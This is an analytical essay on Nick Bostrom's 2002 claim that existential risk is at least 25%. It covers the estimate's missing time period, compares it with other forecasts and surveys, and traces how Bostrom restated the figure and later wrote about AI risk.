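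An estimate made with little rigour can still be useful. In *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Baum (2020) replied to the review that more rigorous methods tend to be less accessible and that better analyses would require large investments. Bostrom was one philosopher writing a broad survey of a neglected subject, so he could hardly have commissioned a panel of experts on every hazard. According to a forum page about Baum's reply, Beard and colleagues accepted that there was a trade-off but thought researchers could easily improve both rigour and accessibility. Bostrom's paper supports their view, because he could have added a rough percentage to each hazard in very little time.

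Rowe and Beard also warn that policymakers and journalists often reduce a published range or bound to a single figure by taking the average or one of the ends. Doing that to Bostrom's estimate makes him sound more optimistic than he was, because "at least 25%, and perhaps considerably more" becomes "about 25%". The working paper lists estimates by hazard, and includes a figure of his for asteroid impacts but not the 25%. Aird's (2020) public database of such estimates keeps the bound, recording the figure as "Probably at or above 25%", with a question mark for the number of years.

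Some published risk estimates were not meant as predictions. Rowe and Beard say that Stern chose his figure for human extinction to justify the highest discount rate he thought defensible in his review of climate economics. They also say that the engineer Martin Hellman deliberately understated the risk of nuclear war so that more people would take it seriously. Nothing suggests that Bostrom adjusted his figure in this way. He presents it as what he believes and says that his case for studying the subject does not depend on it.

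### If the probability were only 1%

Even a risk of about 1%, Bostrom's fallback figure, would be serious, and showing this takes very little philosophy. Roughly 6 billion people were alive in 2002, so a 1% chance of killing them all means 60 million expected deaths, comparable to the toll of the Second World War. This excludes future generations, whose loss Bostrom thought made the stakes far greater.

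Because the stakes were so large, Bostrom proposed a rule he called maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. The rule does not distinguish between okay outcomes, so following it would mean choosing a policy with a 90% chance of a tolerable future over one with an 89% chance of a wonderful one. Bostrom called it a rule of thumb "at best", because morality has other aims too. He wanted it mainly to help people set priorities, since he thought they easily put moral effort into projects that feel good but achieve less.

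Bostrom contrasted maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Whatever we do, a bubble of vacuum decay from a distant galaxy could destroy us tomorrow, so every action has extinction as its worst case. Maximin would then favour whichever action is best if we are about to die out, which Bostrom said means we should all start partying.

Maxipok does not depend on any particular total probability of disaster, because it compares actions by how much they change that probability. The total still affects how much a given effort achieves. A programme that removed a tenth of all existential risk would lower the probability of disaster by 2.5 percentage points if the total were 25%, but by only 0.1 points if it were 1%.

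A high total risk can slightly reduce the value of eliminating a single hazard. Suppose an asteroid defence eliminates an independent 0.5% risk. If there are no other dangers, the chance of an okay outcome rises by 0.5 percentage points. If the other dangers add up to 25%, it rises by only 0.375 points, because in a quarter of the cases where the defence prevents a disaster, something else ruins humanity's prospects anyway.

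Bostrom's policy proposals depend on the 25% to different degrees. More research and better mapping of asteroids would make sense even if the probability were only 1%, and he thought that spending more of defence budgets on preparing for epidemics would probably be worthwhile even if one ignored existential risk. His advice to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones depends on how the hazards compare with each other. His most drastic proposal is that countries should be ready, as a last resort, to attack a state that refuses to regulate a technology capable of destroying the biosphere. He limits this to cases where failing to act would *probably* lead to disaster. The overall estimate, whether 25% or 1%, cannot show that a particular case meets that condition.

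Bostrom also makes a much stronger claim, that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" for anyone acting out of concern for humanity as a whole. He introduces it by saying that the combined risk is very substantial, but he bases it mainly on how bad a disaster would be. At a probability of 1%, he claims only that the risk would deserve very serious attention.

### Small probabilities and vast stakes

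If the stakes are large enough to make a 1% probability decisive, critics may ask why much smaller probabilities shouldn't be decisive too. Suppose the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives on average, so anyone who could describe a terrible enough disaster would have a claim on our money, however far-fetched the disaster was. Bostrom dramatised this problem in a 2009 dialogue, "Pascal's Mugging", in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward that Pascal thinks he will almost certainly not deliver.

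The best reply is that 1% is not a tiny probability. People buy insurance against much less likely losses, and the figure of 60 million deaths includes no future lives. The same arithmetic also works for small changes in the risk. If a million-dollar project lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it would save, on average, six of the 6 billion people then alive, at about $170,000 each. Rich countries often spend more than that per life saved through safety rules.

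This reply works only if the 1% and the one in a billion are reasonable estimates, and the one in a billion is much harder to defend. Nobody can observe whether a project has lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Beard and colleagues quote at the start of their review, thought that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than claims with less at stake. Bostrom thought that high stakes lower the probability needed to justify attention. The two views are compatible, because a danger can deserve investigation before anyone has good enough evidence to estimate its probability.

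Anders Sandberg describes a further weakness of very small estimates in a blog post, *Thinking long-term, vast and slow*. The chance of a mistake in the analysis can be greater than the estimated risk. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their reasoning is wrong, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the risk is about one in 10 million, a hundred times what they calculated. Sandberg recommends several independent arguments for safety, so that a single mistake matters less.

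The possibility of error makes it harder to rely on tiny reductions in risk, but also harder to dismiss Bostrom's fallback. Putting the total risk below 1% means being more than 99% sure that humanity will avoid every hazard on his list, including those nobody has thought of, for as long as it exists.

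## The missing time limit and comparison with surveys and forecasts

A 25% chance of disaster within a century is much more alarming than a 25% chance spread over a thousand years, and Bostrom's sentence could mean either. Anyone comparing his figure with another estimate has to choose a period for it and check which outcome the other estimate covers, because many surveys are only about human extinction.

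### What 25% means per century

Suppose the risk of existential disaster is the same every year and adds up to a total of P over T years. Then

risk per century = 1 − (1 − P)^(100/T)

Here 1 − P is the chance of getting through the whole period without a disaster, and raising it to the power 100/T gives the chance of getting through one century. For a total risk of 25% over 200 years, the chance of getting through both centuries is 75%. The chance of getting through each century is the square root of that, 86.6%, which leaves a risk of 13.4% in each.

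| Period for the 25% | Risk per century | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 25% | 1 in 350 |
| 200 years | 13.4% | 1 in 700 |
| 500 years | 5.6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1,000 years | 2.8% | 1 in 3,500 |

The formula does not work for a period with no end, because a constant yearly risk, however small, eventually makes disaster certain. Someone who puts the total risk for all time at exactly 25% must therefore expect the yearly risk to fall. If it halved each century, the risk in the first century would be 13.4%, and survivors would face another 13.4% over all later centuries. If it fell by only a tenth each century, the risk in the first century would be 2.8%.

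Bostrom's picture is closer to a risk that declines over time than to a constant one. In the abstract of the 2002 paper, he wrote that humankind might be "rapidly approaching a critical phase in its career", because several dangerous technologies could arrive fairly close together. If most of the danger comes during that phase, most of the 25% risk could lie within the next century or two, even though the estimate has no end date.

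### Did Bostrom mean two centuries?

The best evidence that the estimate covers about two centuries is Bostrom's remark just after it about "a couple of centuries or less". He then says that natural hazards seem unlikely to destroy humanity "in the next century or two". Much earlier in the paper, he calls nuclear war and asteroid strikes mere preludes to the existential risks of the 21st century. He was clearly thinking mostly about the near future.

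But that remark concerns only his ranking of the hazards. He had a reason to put a time limit on the ranking, because over a long enough time natural hazards would matter more, and hostile aliens, whom he thought humanity was highly unlikely to meet soon, might matter too. That reason doesn't apply to the total probability.

Other parts of the paper fit better with a figure that has no end date. Bostrom sets out to estimate the chance of creating a posthuman world, without saying by when. His list of existential risks also includes whimpers, which might take a very long time and are hard to date. For example, a slow evolutionary decline could become unavoidable in this century and finish long afterwards.

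Later descriptions also differ on the period the figure covers. Bostrom restated it in 2009 as a probability for this century, while a 2021 version of Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* presents it as an estimate "over the long term".

The reading with no end date assumes the least. Anyone who puts the risk for this century at 25% must put the risk for all time at 25% or more, but someone who puts the risk for all time at 25% can put the risk for this century lower. A reader who attributes a figure of 25% per century to Bostrom is relying on the 2009 restatement.

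### An error message in a database

Aird's database uses each estimate's percentage and number of years to calculate a risk per year and per century. Bostrom gave no time limit, so the spreadsheet has a question mark for his number of years. Both calculated cells therefore show the error "#VALUE!", because the formulas require a number.

The averages therefore exclude Bostrom's figure. The eight estimates of total risk with a usable period have a mean of 18.2% per century and a median of 17.6%. Including Bostrom's 25% would have made little difference. It would have raised the mean to 19.0% if assigned a period of 100 years, or lowered it to 16.5% if assigned 1,000 years.

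The averages deserve little weight. They combine estimates of extinction, existential catastrophe and the collapse of civilization, and the converted figures range from 1.25% to 51% per century. A conference survey counts the same as one person's guess. Aird warns that the estimates are probably not very independent, because many of the people who made them knew each other or had seen each other's numbers.

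### Leslie, Rees and Ord

In a 2006 essay, Bostrom mentioned his figure alongside those of John Leslie and Martin Rees. He gave a time period for each of their estimates but not for his own. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) provides a closer comparison.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Human extinction | Five centuries | At least 30% | At least 6.9% |
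| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | Not stated | At least 25% | Unknown |
| Rees, 2003 | End of our present civilization | To 2100 | At least 50% | At least 51% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | To 2120 | About 1 in 6 | About 17% |

Leslie called the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent", which implies a risk of at least 30%. Wikipedia's article converts this to about 9% per century, which is too high, since 9% per century would compound to almost 38% over five centuries. Because Leslie's estimate covers only extinction, his total for all existential disasters should be at least as high. He therefore agrees with Bostrom's 25% minimum if Bostrom's estimate covers five centuries or longer. Over one century, the two can't be compared without knowing how likely Leslie considered existential disasters that people survive.

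Rees put the chance that "our present civilization on Earth" would not survive to 2100 at 50%, twice Bostrom's minimum for existential disaster, but people might rebuild after a collapse. If half of the collapses Rees feared were permanent or led to extinction, they would account for a 25% risk of existential disaster by 2100, but he didn't estimate that fraction.

Ord estimates the probability of almost the same outcome as Bostrom. As Aird explains in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Ord counts extinction, a collapse from which humanity can't recover, and a dystopia it can't escape. His estimate of one in six for the next hundred years is lower than Bostrom's 25% if that figure covers one century, but higher than the 13.4% per century it implies if it covers two. If Ord is right about the next hundred years, a 10% risk over all the time after that would bring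 the total to 25%.

Ord also gave a figure with no end date, which is more relevant to Bostrom's sentence. He put the chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and achieves something close to its best possible future at about 50%. His estimate of the total risk should therefore be between one-sixth and one-half. It would be one-half only if every future short of that standard counted as an existential catastrophe, which Ord need not accept.

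Ord cautioned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Applied to his total, that gives a range of about 6% to 50%, which includes Bostrom's 25%. Aird thought even this range surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and the spread of other estimates supports his view. The philosopher William MacAskill put existential risk in the 21st century at 1%, although he and Ord had worked closely together for years and used much of the same evidence. For engineered pandemics, the entries in Aird's database range from Ord's 3% for existential catastrophe over a century to James Fodor's 0.0002% for extinction, which Fodor offered mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord.

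### The Oxford conference of 2008

Surveying a group can at least average out individual eccentricities. In an informal survey at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, participants gave their best guesses of the chances of various disasters before 2100. The median for human extinction from any cause was 19% (Sandberg and Bostrom, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, 2008).

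| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

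The medians for AI stand out because they are the same for killing a billion people and for killing everyone. Participants seem to have thought that a superintelligence dangerous enough to kill a billion people would kill everyone. They expected most pandemics and wars, even terrible ones, to leave survivors.

"All wars" already includes nuclear wars, so they should not be counted twice. Without the separate entry for nuclear wars, the medians for extinction add up to 16.6%. The remaining 2.4 points might reflect hazards that the survey left out, such as asteroids, resource shortages and a totalitarian world government, all of which participants suggested. But the medians for individual risks don't have to add up to the median for the overall risk, so the difference may mean nothing.

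Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, which could have raised the medians. They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total probability when a question lists the separate ways something could happen. The participants had chosen to spend several days at a conference about catastrophes, and Bostrom had given its opening remarks. Their answers are some evidence that his level of concern was normal among people interested in the subject, but not an independent check on it.

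With those cautions, the survey's 19% is close to Bostrom's minimum of 25%, even if he was considering only a single century. Existential disasters that people survive would have to add only 6 percentage points to make up the difference.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions, ran a much more careful exercise from June to October 2022. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts on those threats, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about political and economic events a couple of years ahead at most.

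The participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and revised them. They also had to write down their reasons and could win prizes for good ones, according to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.

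| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

The expert forecasts in the AI rows come from AI specialists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the two groups differed most in percentage points on AI and came closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as the evidence about each hazard.

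Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of debate, neither side had substantially changed the other's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Since the two sides didn't converge, their starting assumptions probably account for much of the difference between them, as they could for the gap between Bostrom and his critics.

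The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, so they scored participants on how well they predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. High scorers tended to give lower estimates of risk. But the method rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, and superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

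Self-selection could have pushed the experts' estimates up, because people who already worried about extinction may have been more willing to spend months debating it. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

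The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of respondents. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. Experts and superforecasters are more used to thinking about small probabilities and were probably less affected, but nobody had tested this in the tournament.

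### A thousand years instead of eighty

A smaller project in 2023 shows how much a disagreement can narrow when forecasts cover a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to work out why they disagreed. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

By the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. "Existential catastrophe" here covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, the medians were 40% and 30%, a ratio of four to three instead of more than 160 to one.

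Their beliefs about timing explain part of this. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly, while the worried group compared advanced AI to the arrival of humans, which drove many large animals to extinction.

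The sceptics did not necessarily accept a version of Bostrom's 25%, because the wider question included a halving of the population and very low average well-being, and humanity might recover from either. Still, a person can find 25% absurd for this century and accept something like it for the next millennium. Bostrom gave no period, so people who disagree about his figure may easily be assuming different ones.

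### What the early results reveal

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

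This is a reason to raise their old forecasts of extinction, and a survey held after the tournament suggests roughly how far. The superforecasters who took part had given a 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. When they assumed that AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070, they gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Under the same assumption, experts went from 2% to 6% by 2100, and gave 7% by 2200. So by their own reasoning, faster progress should raise the superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI several times over, but leave it far below 25%.

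The results don't show which group to trust on extinction. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the short-term questions, and accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Individual participants also did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Such a rule would always be correct about extinction until extinction happened. More questions will have answers in 2030.

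Even survival until 2100 would be weak evidence against a 25% estimate. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 25% while the other gives it 1%. They therefore give survival 75% and 99%, so if humanity survives, your confidence in the second forecaster should rise from 50% to only about 57%.

Newer surveys concentrate on AI. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) discusses a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned LEAP, its panel of experts and superforecasters on AI. Both groups thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Such an event could kill many people without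 threatening humanity's survival, so this result can't count for or against Bostrom's minimum.

### Matching the outcome and the period

One way to compare the general surveys with Bostrom's figure is to keep the surveys' end date of 2100 and calculate how much probability the disasters that people *survive* would have to add to reach 25%. Another is to keep the surveys' outcome, extinction, and calculate how long the total probability would take to reach 25% if the risk continued at the same rate.

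| Group | Extinction by 2100 | Needed from other disasters by 2100 | Time for extinction alone to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 19% | 6 points | About 130 years |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 6% | 19 points | About 360 years |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 1% | 24 points | About 2,200 years |

If Bostrom meant this century, his estimate is very hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' answers. They gave a 9% chance to any catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, including extinction. Even if all such catastrophes did permanent damage, at least another 16 points would have to come from disasters without mass death, such as a permanent world dictatorship or a superintelligence that keeps people alive but wastes their future. The tournament's main questions didn't cover these, so the estimates could still be compatible, but someone so doubtful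 about extinction would have to be unusually pessimistic about politics or AI to reach 25%.

The experts come closer to Bostrom's 25%. Their 20% for catastrophe by 2100 is 5 points short, assuming again that all the damage is permanent. That assumption is generous, since most of humanity would survive many of these catastrophes and might well rebuild. If Bostrom's 25% covers two centuries with equal risk in each, the risk in the first is 13.4%. The experts' 6% for extinction is a little over 7 points lower, a gap that other disasters could plausibly fill for anyone who shares his broad definition.

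Because Bostrom's estimate has no end date, none of these forecasts contradicts it. The superforecasters' 1% would be compatible with his 25% if danger continued at a similar level for a couple of thousand years, but not if humanity became safe soon after 2100. The tournament's main forecasts stop at 2100, so they can't be used to tell which of these is more likely.

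## What Bostrom said about the number after 2002

Bostrom repeated his figure in talks and articles for several years, not always accurately. By 2013 he was quoting other people's estimates instead of giving his own. Most of his later remarks about risk concern AI, which accounts for only part of the total.

### Twenty percent in 2005

In July 2005 Bostrom gave a talk at TEDGlobal, a conference for a general audience, titled *A philosophical quest for our biggest problems* (Bostrom 2005). The problems he named were death, existential risk, and the fact that life is usually less wonderful than it could be. He said he had written a long paper on existential risk, in which he had called it a mistake to assign a probability of "less than 20 percent".

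The figure in the paper is 25%. Bostrom probably misremembered it, since he was describing what he had already written and gave the correct figure in print six months later. As in the original sentence, he gave a minimum and criticized anyone who went below it. He made a bigger error about John Leslie, saying that Leslie gave humanity a 50% chance of failing to survive this century, when Leslie's figure was 30% over five centuries.

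Bostrom advised taking the exact figures "with a big grain of salt". His next argument didn't depend on them, because it concerned the value of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, whatever the total risk. He thought that reduction could be worth 10³² lives if humanity could one day settle the Virgo supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

### Two versions in 2006

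Bostrom's next statement was in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (2006), written for the World Economic Forum's annual magazine *Global Agenda*. He said he had argued in 2001 that it would be "misguided" to set the probability below 25%. He did not defend the figure again or withdraw it.

Bostrom did warn that the estimates published by a small group of authors could be too high, because people who think the risk is large may be more likely to write books about it. As a made-up example, suppose that 10 of 100 scholars put the risk at 30% and the other 90 put it at 2%, for an average of 4.8%. If five of the worried scholars publish and only two of the others do, the average published estimate is 22%.

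Bostrom replied that everybody who had looked seriously at the issue agreed that the risks were considerable. That doesn't solve the problem, because someone who looked seriously, found the risk tiny and moved on to another subject would probably not have written a book about it. He also repeated his fallback from 2002, that even a risk of about 1% would be worth taking seriously, which is a better reply.

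The blog post *Doom soon?* (March 2006) credits Bostrom with the view that humankind has about a 50% chance of being annihilated this century. He gave no such estimate in the article. The blogger may have confused him with Martin Rees, whose fifty-fifty odds for our present civilization Bostrom had quoted.

Later in 2006 Bostrom spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of machines more intelligent than humans. According to IEET's transcript, he said that he had written a paper "where I said 25%", and that all the numbers he had quoted were "really grabbed from a hat, to some extent". He left out "at least", so listeners could easily have taken 25% for his best estimate rather than the lowest he had considered reasonable.

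The remark about the hat is also hard to reconcile with the word "misguided". If 25% was arbitrary, Bostrom had no grounds for criticizing someone who chose 15%. But he qualified the remark with "to some extent", and he may have meant that only the exact number was arbitrary. He did stand by its rough size. He told the audience that all those who had studied the risk agreed it was very high, although he had just repeated his warning that worried people are more likely to publish.

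By then he had moved superintelligence up his list of hazards and nuclear war down. In *Global Agenda* he wrote that existing nuclear stockpiles were probably too small to cause human extinction, even in an all-out war. Yet he gave the same 25% in both the article and the talk. The changes might have cancelled out, but he was more likely quoting his old figure without working out a new one.

Bostrom also suggested in the talk why people neglect existential risk, whatever its probability. Researchers had asked people how much they would pay to save birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People who would pay about the same to save a hundred times as many birds may also fail to respond to how much worse extinction would be than an ordinary disaster.

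### Other people's estimates in 2013

Bostrom appears to have last put forward the 25% figure in print as his own in a 2009 essay, which applied it to this century. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he wrote that estimates of 10–20% for this century were "fairly typical among those who have examined the issue". He added that the most reasonable estimate might be substantially higher or lower, but did not give his own. The 2008 Oxford survey's median estimate of 19% for extinction falls within the 10–20% range.

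| Date | Form | Figure | Period | How he presented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Article | At least 25% | None | His own opinion |
| July 2005 | Talk | At least 20% | None | What he had written in his paper |
| January 2006 | Article | At least 25% | None | What he had argued in 2001 |
| 2006 | Talk | 25% | None | What he had written a few years earlier |
| 2009 | Essay | At least 25% | This century | His earlier judgment, restated |
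| 2013 | Article | 10–20% | This century | Typical of other people's estimates |

In 2013 Bostrom retreated, at least in tone, from his 2002 judgment. He had said then only that the best estimate might be higher than 25%, but now he allowed that it might be well below 10–20%, at least for this century.

Bostrom could still have believed the 2002 sentence, because it has no time limit. Even if the risk this century is only 10%, a risk of about 17% over all later centuries brings the total to 25%. The 2009 version is harder to reconcile with the new range, because anyone who still thought it misguided to go below 25% for this century would have to say that the typical researcher was misguided, and Bostrom didn't say that.

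Bostrom had also changed his definition of probability. In 2002 he used the word to mean "the best current subjective estimate" of a bad outcome. In 2013 he described it as roughly the degree of belief that "an ideally reasonable observer" should have, given the available evidence. Because nobody is an ideally reasonable observer, someone using the new definition can consistently hold an opinion about the risk and still suspect that the right probability is quite different.

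The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, said more bluntly in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, "It is not possible to quantify rigorously the total level of existential risk." Scientists can measure the danger from asteroids, but they have no rigorous way to predict how people will use technologies that don't exist yet, which the institute thought were linked to most of the biggest risks. It also warned against concentrating on small risks just because they are easier to measure.

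All of this was also true in 2002, when Bostrom gave a number anyway. By 2013 he had less need for a number. He wrote that perhaps the strongest reason to call the total risk significant was how much could be lost.

That argument shows that even a small risk would matter. It gives no evidence that the risk is large, so it can't replace the 2002 estimate for someone who wants to know how likely a disaster is.

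### Allowing for mistakes in the estimate

In the same 2013 paper, Bostrom argued that the possibility of a mistaken risk assessment has to be included in the probability itself. He drew on a 2010 paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. Suppose an analysis A finds that a catastrophe X is extremely improbable. The overall probability of X is then

P(X) = P(A is sound) × P(X if A is sound) + P(A is flawed) × P(X if A is flawed)

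When the analysis gives a very small probability, the second part of the sum can be much larger than the first, as in Sandberg's example of the physicists. Bostrom thought this often happens with risks that involve new technology, complicated social changes or poorly understood natural events.

The correction matters much less when the first estimate is already substantial. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and that the probability of disaster is 20% if it does.

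| Probability according to the analysis | Probability after allowing for error |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
| 25% | 24.5% |
| 60% | 56% |

An estimate of one in 100,000 rises to one in 50, while an estimate of 25% hardly changes. High estimates can even fall, because analysts can exaggerate a danger as well as miss one.

This is a good argument against near-certainty that humanity is safe, but much weaker support for a minimum of 25%. If someone puts the risk at 5% but admits a one-in-five chance that their analysis is badly wrong, the total would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100%, or 24%, even if disaster were certain whenever the analysis was wrong.

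The correction also requires another subjective judgment, about how probable the disaster is if the analysis fails. Bostrom says this probability may be fairly high, but it could also be tiny. For example, finding an error in a proof that a bridge is safe doesn't make it likely that the bridge will fall.

### Statements about AI since 2014

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made him best known for his work on the dangers of AI. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, he said that one aim of the book was to draw attention to the idea that successful AI research could bring an existential risk worth taking seriously, which does not imply any particular probability of disaster.

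One listener reported online, from memory, that Bostrom put the risk of doom below 50% in a lecture on the book, and another thought his 2014 estimate was below 20%. Both could be right, but without a recording or transcript, nobody can tell which outcome and period he had in mind. In a third report, a listener paraphrased Bostrom as saying in an interview, around the time of his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, that his estimate had gone up, at least when he included dangers other than AI. That would be useful evidence if the paraphrase is accurate, but it includes no percentage.

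Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, recalls that Bostrom told *Business Insider* in 2019 that AI was a bigger threat to human existence than climate change. Someone could agree with that while putting the risk from AI at 1% and the risk from climate change at 0.1%. In 2025 he told *The London Standard* that the speed of recent progress had impressed him and that the world seemed to be on track towards artificial general intelligence, or AI as capable as humans. He could hold this view about timing with either a high or a low estimate of the danger.

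In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers how people might live if AI solved most of their problems. He could ask that question without thinking such success likely, so the book gives no reason to think he had become more optimistic.

### The 97% that is not an estimate

Readers could easily mistake the largest number in Bostrom's recent work on AI for a forecast. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks whether people alive today would live longer on average if someone launched superintelligence immediately than if nobody ever did. He assumes that they have 40 years left without superintelligence. Medicine developed with its help could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

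Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then increases average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The 97% is a break-even point. Bostrom doesn't say that the risk is anywhere near that high.

The threshold depends on how much people stand to gain. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the break-even point would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The danger from AI is the same in both calculations, so neither result estimates it. Bostrom labels these thresholds "acceptable" risks in his tables, which makes them easier to misread. In this simple model, "acceptable" means only that average life expectancy goes up.

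In a more detailed version, Bostrom lets the risk fall over time as researchers make AI safer, and calculates how long to wait before launching. If the risk starts low, it is usually best to launch at once. If it starts higher, the best delay is typically several years, though it can be longer when the risk is very high and safety research is slow. He tries a wide range of starting risks, including some he calls "perhaps unrealistically extreme", without choosing one as his own.

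Bostrom writes that launching superintelligence "entails substantial risk", using the adjective he had applied to existential disaster in 2002. He also calls Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, "extremely pessimistic". His own estimate is therefore presumably well above zero and well below 100%, a range that includes nearly every figure in the debate.

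The model also leaves out most of what made existential risk important to him. It counts only people already alive, and its disaster is universal death, so it omits futures in which people survive with their prospects ruined. In a preface to the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted on an internet forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimizing existential risk, but said it "might never get done".

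Even if Bostrom gave a clear estimate of the risk from AI, readers could not infer his estimate of the total existential risk from it. He expects a well-designed superintelligence to reduce other dangers, for example by helping to prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. Suppose the total risk is 15% without superintelligence, and a successful launch would cut it to 3%. If the launch itself has a 10% chance of causing disaster, the total risk with superintelligence is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97), or 12.7%. Someone could therefore think that AI carries a 10% risk of disaster and also that it lowers the total risk.

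Bostrom thinks events have borne out some of his worries. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Raskin asked whether he felt lucky that his subject had become so prominent. Bostrom answered that it would have been better if his work on how things could go wrong had turned out wrong. He called the difficulties with alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, "an unfortunate vindication". These difficulties support his decision to take the problem seriously, but someone who had put the total risk at 5% could claim the same vindication.

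### Did he decline to give a number?

By 2009, Bostrom had repeated his 2002 figure, or something close to it, at least four times. He seems to have stopped repeating it after that, but "declined" would suggest that somebody asked and he refused. In the 2013 paper he offered no total of his own, and Raskin didn't ask him for one.

Bostrom has given several reasons to distrust such numbers. They depend heavily on subjective judgment, no rigorous method can produce them, and the case for reducing the risk doesn't require a high probability. But he has not said that any of these reasons made him stop quoting 25%. He had already made the first and third points by 2006, when he was still quoting it.

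Any other explanation is a guess. He may have lowered his estimate for this century. He may also have thought a range shared by other researchers would persuade more readers than his own opinion, especially in *Global Policy*, the journal that published the 2013 paper. The Future of Humanity Institute's FAQ offers some support for the second explanation. In it, the institute complains that "blustering doomsayers" make even sensible work on existential risk look silly by association. If Bostrom, its director, shared that worry, he had a reason to be careful about publishing a personal estimate higher than most of his colleagues'.
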